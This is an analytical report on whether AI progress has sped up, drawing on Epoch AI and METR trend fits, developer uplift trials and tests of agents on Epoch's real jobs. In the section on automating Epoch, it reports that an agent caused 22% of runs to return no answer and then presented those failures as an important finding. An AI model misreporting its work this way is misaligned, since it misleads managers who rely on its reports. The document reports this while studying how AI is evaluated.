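The first two rows come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which links the change to the rise of reasoning models and to companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, which strengthens the behavior that led to it. The April 2024 date fits this explanation imperfectly, because the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out that September, as Epoch AI notes in the analysis behind the third row. But if those models caused a sudden jump, a fitted line with a single bend might bend upward before the jump to fit the points after it.

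Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the claim more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later models' results, mainly over the following six months. It did this for four measures: Epoch AI's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the second version of WeirdML.

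The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data do not give a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best.

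The last row of the table concerns a further acceleration. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff spent eleven weeks at the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the earlier period starts in March 2024, this speedup would be in addition to the acceleration that Epoch AI found.

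Reasonable changes to the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR says this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look too fast, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the index is the measurement left in the public version, which omits a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration.

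### How independent are these findings?

Faster progress on all four measures would be stronger evidence if the measures were unrelated, because an error in any one of them would then matter little. But they test many of the same models, so one unusually strong release can change more than one trend. They also rely heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check. Such tasks are equally convenient for reinforcement learning, which needs a quick and reliable way to decide when to give a reward.

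Separate measures can agree because both rely mostly on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose models used to improve by 10 points a year at everything. Developers then begin training heavily on checkable tasks, and progress on those doubles to 20 points a year while progress on all other work stays at 10. An index with 70% checkable tasks would speed up from 10 to 17 points a year, and an index with 90% would speed up to 19. The two would agree closely, and both would be accurate for the tasks they include, but neither would show that progress on other work had not sped up.

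The mathematics index contains no coding tasks, which makes it unlikely that the 2024 acceleration came only from a peculiarity of coding benchmarks. However, its answers, like those to coding tasks, are easy to check, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have shown the same acceleration on tasks that are harder to check.

WeirdML is an informative exception because it involves code. Models get only five attempts to submit a working program and have no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. If progress had accelerated equally across all programming, the acceleration should have appeared there too. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so a change of speed is hard to detect.

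Anthropic's index is probably even closer to METR's time horizons than Epoch AI's is. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ, but the article's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more agentic and coding tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch AI's. If so, faster growth on Anthropic's index and on METR's chart may largely reflect the same improvement in agentic coding.

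Anthropic's index also includes internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's method. Private tasks are less likely to leak, but *Over eight months of progress in two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its own benchmarks than for others, which would inflate its scores.

New benchmarks soon influence training too. AI Engineer (2026) reports that Datacurve produces training data for coding models and built DeepSWE partly to test whether that data improved them, and that leading AI companies have adopted the benchmark. A developer can use DeepSWE scores to choose training data without training on its 113 tasks. Later models would then tend to improve fastest at the kind of work DeepSWE measures, and their scores would also rise on other benchmarks with similar tasks.

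## Do benchmark gains predict gains in real work?

Newer models that score higher on benchmarks generally do better at real work too, but the size of a benchmark gain is a poor guide to how much time a new model saves. Nearly all the scores discussed so far come from models working alone on tasks prepared in advance. In most paid programming, a person chooses the task, explains it, checks the result and often fixes it. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much AI improves people's work, and they measure it by comparing people who work with different AI models or with none.

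### Success alone and time saved

AI Engineer's write-up of a talk by METR's Joel Becker contrasts two METR projects. METR's time horizons measure what an agent can finish without help. Its trials with software developers measure what happens when people can use AI in their existing work, and either result can improve without the other.

Suppose a programmer can do a job by hand in 60 minutes. Explaining it to an agent takes 10 minutes, and checking the result takes another 20. If the agent fails, the programmer notices and either repairs the agent's work in 15 minutes or does the whole job by hand.

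| Agent's success rate alone | Average time if failures are redone by hand | Average time if failures are repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 80% | 42 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 95% | 33 minutes | 31 minutes |

If the programmer has to redo failed tasks, improving an agent's score from 20% to 50% still saves no time over doing the job by hand, which takes an hour. Going from 50% to 80% saves 18 minutes. If failures are easy to repair, even the weakest agent saves 18 minutes, and later improvements add much less. An agent whose work took five minutes to check instead of 20 would cut every time in the table by 15 minutes, but its benchmark score would stay the same.

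Writing code is also only part of most jobs. In July, METR (2026) used a standard formula from economics to estimate how faster coding affects a researcher's total output:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which output rises, β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before using AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ describes how easily extra code can replace other work. METR does not know the right value of σ for AI research, so it tests a range. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time in the best way. The next table applies it to a researcher who spent half their time coding before using AI.

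| Speed-up in coding | Output if σ = 0 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times |
| 16 times | 1.9 times | 4.0 times | 8.5 times |

When σ is 0, every result needs a fixed amount of both kinds of work. The other work therefore limits output, which can never double however fast the coding gets. When σ is 2, code can replace much of the other work. For example, a researcher might run many experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. A new model that raised the coding speed-up from 4 times to 16 times would add less than 20% to output if σ is 0, but would more than triple it if σ is 2.

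### METR's trials with developers

METR's first developer trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. DeepSeek's R1 had already resolved almost half of SWE-bench Verified when the trial began. The result is dated because it describes the tools of early 2025, but it shows that good benchmark scores do not guarantee that AI will save time.

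METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reported the results in an update explaining why it no longer trusts the method.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
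| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest a time saving, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

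One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Even a few such omissions can hide most of AI's benefit. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that take two hours either way and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial finds no saving.

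Agents have also made working time harder to measure. A developer who supervises two agents for two hours may finish two tasks but record two hours for each. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers chose different kinds of task when they had agents, and some said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions. Comparing only completion times could overstate the benefit of agents if the code is worse, or understate it if the work includes better tests.

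METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is firmer, stating that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". The intervals alone do not establish this, and the case for it also depends on interviews with developers and on the tasks and people missing from the trial.

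The benefit of AI also grew much less than the models' time horizons did. Taken at face value, the change from 19% slower to 18% faster means AI-assisted work became about 1.45 times as fast relative to work by hand, though this estimate is very uncertain. METR's time horizons rose about fivefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released as the first trial began, to Claude Opus 4.5, released during the second. The two numbers measure different things, so a fivefold longer horizon does not imply a fivefold saving of time.

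### Two generations of AI on the same task

Studies can avoid the problem of developers who won't work without AI by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud piloted this method by randomly assigning people to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model.

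In the pilot, people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had an AI model, so this speed-up is the benefit of the newer model over the older one, not over working by hand. That makes the pilot unusually relevant to measuring progress between generations. The researchers also chose the task, so participants could not hold back tasks.

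Fable 5 also leads Opus 4.6 by 27 points on SWE-bench Pro, but no formula converts that lead into a speed-up of 1.8 times.

The speed-up also depends on the point at which the researchers compare the two groups. Optimisation usually gets harder as the easy savings run out. In a hypothetical version of the experiment, people with the older model might cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours. People with the newer model might reach 20 minutes after 4.4 hours and 18 minutes after eight. They would reach the 20-minute mark 1.8 times as fast, but their final script would take only 10% less time to run. Which difference matters more depends on whether a team needs a particular result soon or wants the best script it can get in a day.

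The pilot covers a single task, and METR publishes such notes with less review than its main research. The task also has a clear numerical goal that an agent can check by running the script, and recent models are strongest on tasks of this kind. Even if the same speed-up held for all of a researcher's coding, their total output would rise by less, because coding is only part of the job. By METR's formula, a person who spends half their time coding would produce about 1.3 times as much if σ were 0.

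### More projects but no more papers

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a larger, randomised trial among quantitative social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Starting in March 2026, the company gave 400 of them two months' access to Claude Code and surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

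This is consistent with a bottleneck. If an agent speeds up data cleaning and analysis, a researcher can start more projects, but each still needs an argument, a draft and revisions. Six months may also be too short for many new projects to become papers.

The experiment probably understates the effect on heavy users of the tool, because its average combines researchers who changed how they worked with many who did not. The two groups' use of AI differed only modestly. For data analysis, 42% of the researchers with free access used AI, compared with 35% of the control group. For robustness checks, which test whether a result survives changes to the analysis, the figures were 39% and 28%.

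Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own. They produced more research than non-adopters, and an automated grader rated their work higher for quality. Unlike the randomised trial, this comparison can't show whether agents raise output, because people who adopt new tools early may already have been more productive. The same caution applies when companies compare their heaviest AI users with everyone else.

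### Epoch AI's own jobs

Another approach keeps the model working alone but replaces benchmark tasks with real ones. In an early attempt in February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave the best agents available the tasks that made up Ho's own job, and they failed every one. Ho argued that benchmarks were all running into the same bottlenecks, and that people should regularly test AI on their ordinary work even if the grading is partly subjective.

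Epoch AI then expanded the test, and in the October version it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

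In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded each piece of work against a rubric of the requirements that a human employee would have to meet. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and 100% means that Epoch would be willing to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, at 65%.

The models may have met the easier requirements, so meeting 65% of the requirements does not mean they did 65% of the work. An employee who submitted any of this work would have been told to revise it. Only an expert would notice some of the faults. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, and checking it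 carefully would have used up some of the time the agent had saved.

The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. Even with many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

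Epoch AI tested newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index. The newest models had therefore improved on the index without meeting the standard that matters to an employer.

A pass or fail verdict can hide a lot of progress, as it does on coding benchmarks. A model that went from meeting 65% of a task's requirements to meeting 90% would still fail. Epoch also drops tasks that models have mastered. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they had kept the task and given the leading models full marks on it, those models' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%.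 If Epoch keeps removing solved tasks, its scores could stay flat while it hands over more and more of its work to models.

### Is progress slower on tasks that need judgement?

Kinniment and colleagues at METR similarly report in their November update that time horizons are still growing exponentially on tasks that a program can check, but that models are still behind people on tasks that call for judgement.

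Models could score far below human experts on judgement tasks and still be catching up as fast as they did in coding. To compare the rates of improvement, researchers need results from successive models on both kinds of task.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and a strong result on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of the assessment before METR approved the final text.

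Some comparisons show a newer model gaining on checked tasks but not on judged ones. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2 made large gains over Claude Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and minimal ones on others. Opus 5.5 stayed ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge compares finished professional work. Mowshowitz expects most users to see little difference on everyday tasks and recommends Fable 5.2 for long or difficult ones. This is one commentator's opinion, and the two models belong to different product lines. Still, a user with mostly easy tasks may gain almost nothing from a model that is much better at hard ones, because the older model already did the easy ones well.

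The Remote Labor Index gives the opposite impression. It tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the highest success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Two of the models also have scores on coding benchmarks.

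| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Gain in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 8.3% | 16.1% | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 69.2% | 80.3% | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| FrontierCode (Diamond) | 13.4% | 29.3% | 15.9 | 2.7 |

The gain on freelance projects, measured in odds, falls between the gains on the two coding benchmarks. So for this pair of models, the coding scores predicted the direction and rough size of the gain in very different work, but not the success rate. Fable 5 resolved four fifths of the SWE-bench Pro tasks but completed less than a sixth of the freelance projects. Mowshowitz adds that Fable 5.2 made another large gain on the index.

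A client still cannot use most of the results. According to a commenter on the article by Hong and colleagues, about 46% of the failed work on the index's 240 projects was below professional standard, and another 36% was incomplete or malformed. A freelancer might be able to fix some of those failures in minutes but have to redo others, and a completion rate does not show the difference.

### Acceptance in live projects

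Software projects hold a much larger record of real work. In February, METR put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code at about 4%. A commit is a saved set of changes, so this share measures how much people use the tool, not how much of its work they keep. The share of proposed changes that a project accepts is a misleading measure of progress because people choose which tasks to delegate to AI.

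A programmer might give an older model ten easy repairs, of which the project accepts nine. The project accepts all ten when the next model does them, so the programmer also gives that model ten hard repairs, of which the project accepts five. The acceptance rate falls from 90% to 75%, although the newer model is better at both kinds of repair and produces 15 accepted changes instead of nine.

Programmers raise the acceptance rate when they discard an agent's bad attempts before anyone else sees them or repair its code before proposing it, so the rate partly reflects human work. Busy maintainers may lower it by ignoring good changes, or by rejecting them because they do not want the feature. METR's review of SWE-bench patches avoided these problems because every model was given the same issues and nobody repaired its code, but it also removed the human help that an agent normally gets.

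Records of people's sessions with agents have a related weakness. METR's Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff to find an upper limit on the time that agents save. Such estimates run high partly because people ask agents for things they would never have made by hand. If an agent makes an optional chart that would have taken a person three hours, the chart is useful, but the agent has not saved three hours of work.

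### Do benchmarks overstate or understate usefulness?

Benchmark gains may overstate gains in real work because designers favour clear, well-prepared tasks that are easy to grade, while much real work starts with finding out what somebody wants. Hong and colleagues add that designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from old ones rather than to match a human standard, and that companies sometimes train models for the tests. Scores can then rise quickly while work that nobody has prepared for the model stays as hard as before.

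Benchmarks may understate how useful models are in real work, because most leave out the person using the model. Someone who works with an agent can correct a misunderstanding after two minutes, point out a failed test or ask for another attempt. On LongCLI-Bench, feedback from the tests alone more than tripled Claude Opus 4.6's success rate. People can also choose when to use the model. If a model always succeeds on the same 30% of tasks, its benchmark score is 30%, but a user who has learned to recognise those tasks will find it almost completely reliable on the tasks they give it.

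Whether a benchmark understates or overstates a model's usefulness depends mostly on how easily the user can spot and repair mistakes. A developer with good tests can get a lot from a model that often fails, so benchmarks probably understate usefulness most in such work. A research manager who receives a plausible report with a false finding may have to redo the analysis to discover the problem, so a high benchmark score is more likely to mislead in that case.

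Even close access to a company does not conclusively show how much AI is speeding up its work. When METR assessed this for research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A company choosing between two models can more easily answer the narrower question of which one helps its staff more by randomly assigning the models to them on the same tasks, as METR did in its pilot. The company should include some tasks that need judgement, count the time spent on checking and repairs, and have the finished work graded by someone who does not know which model was used.
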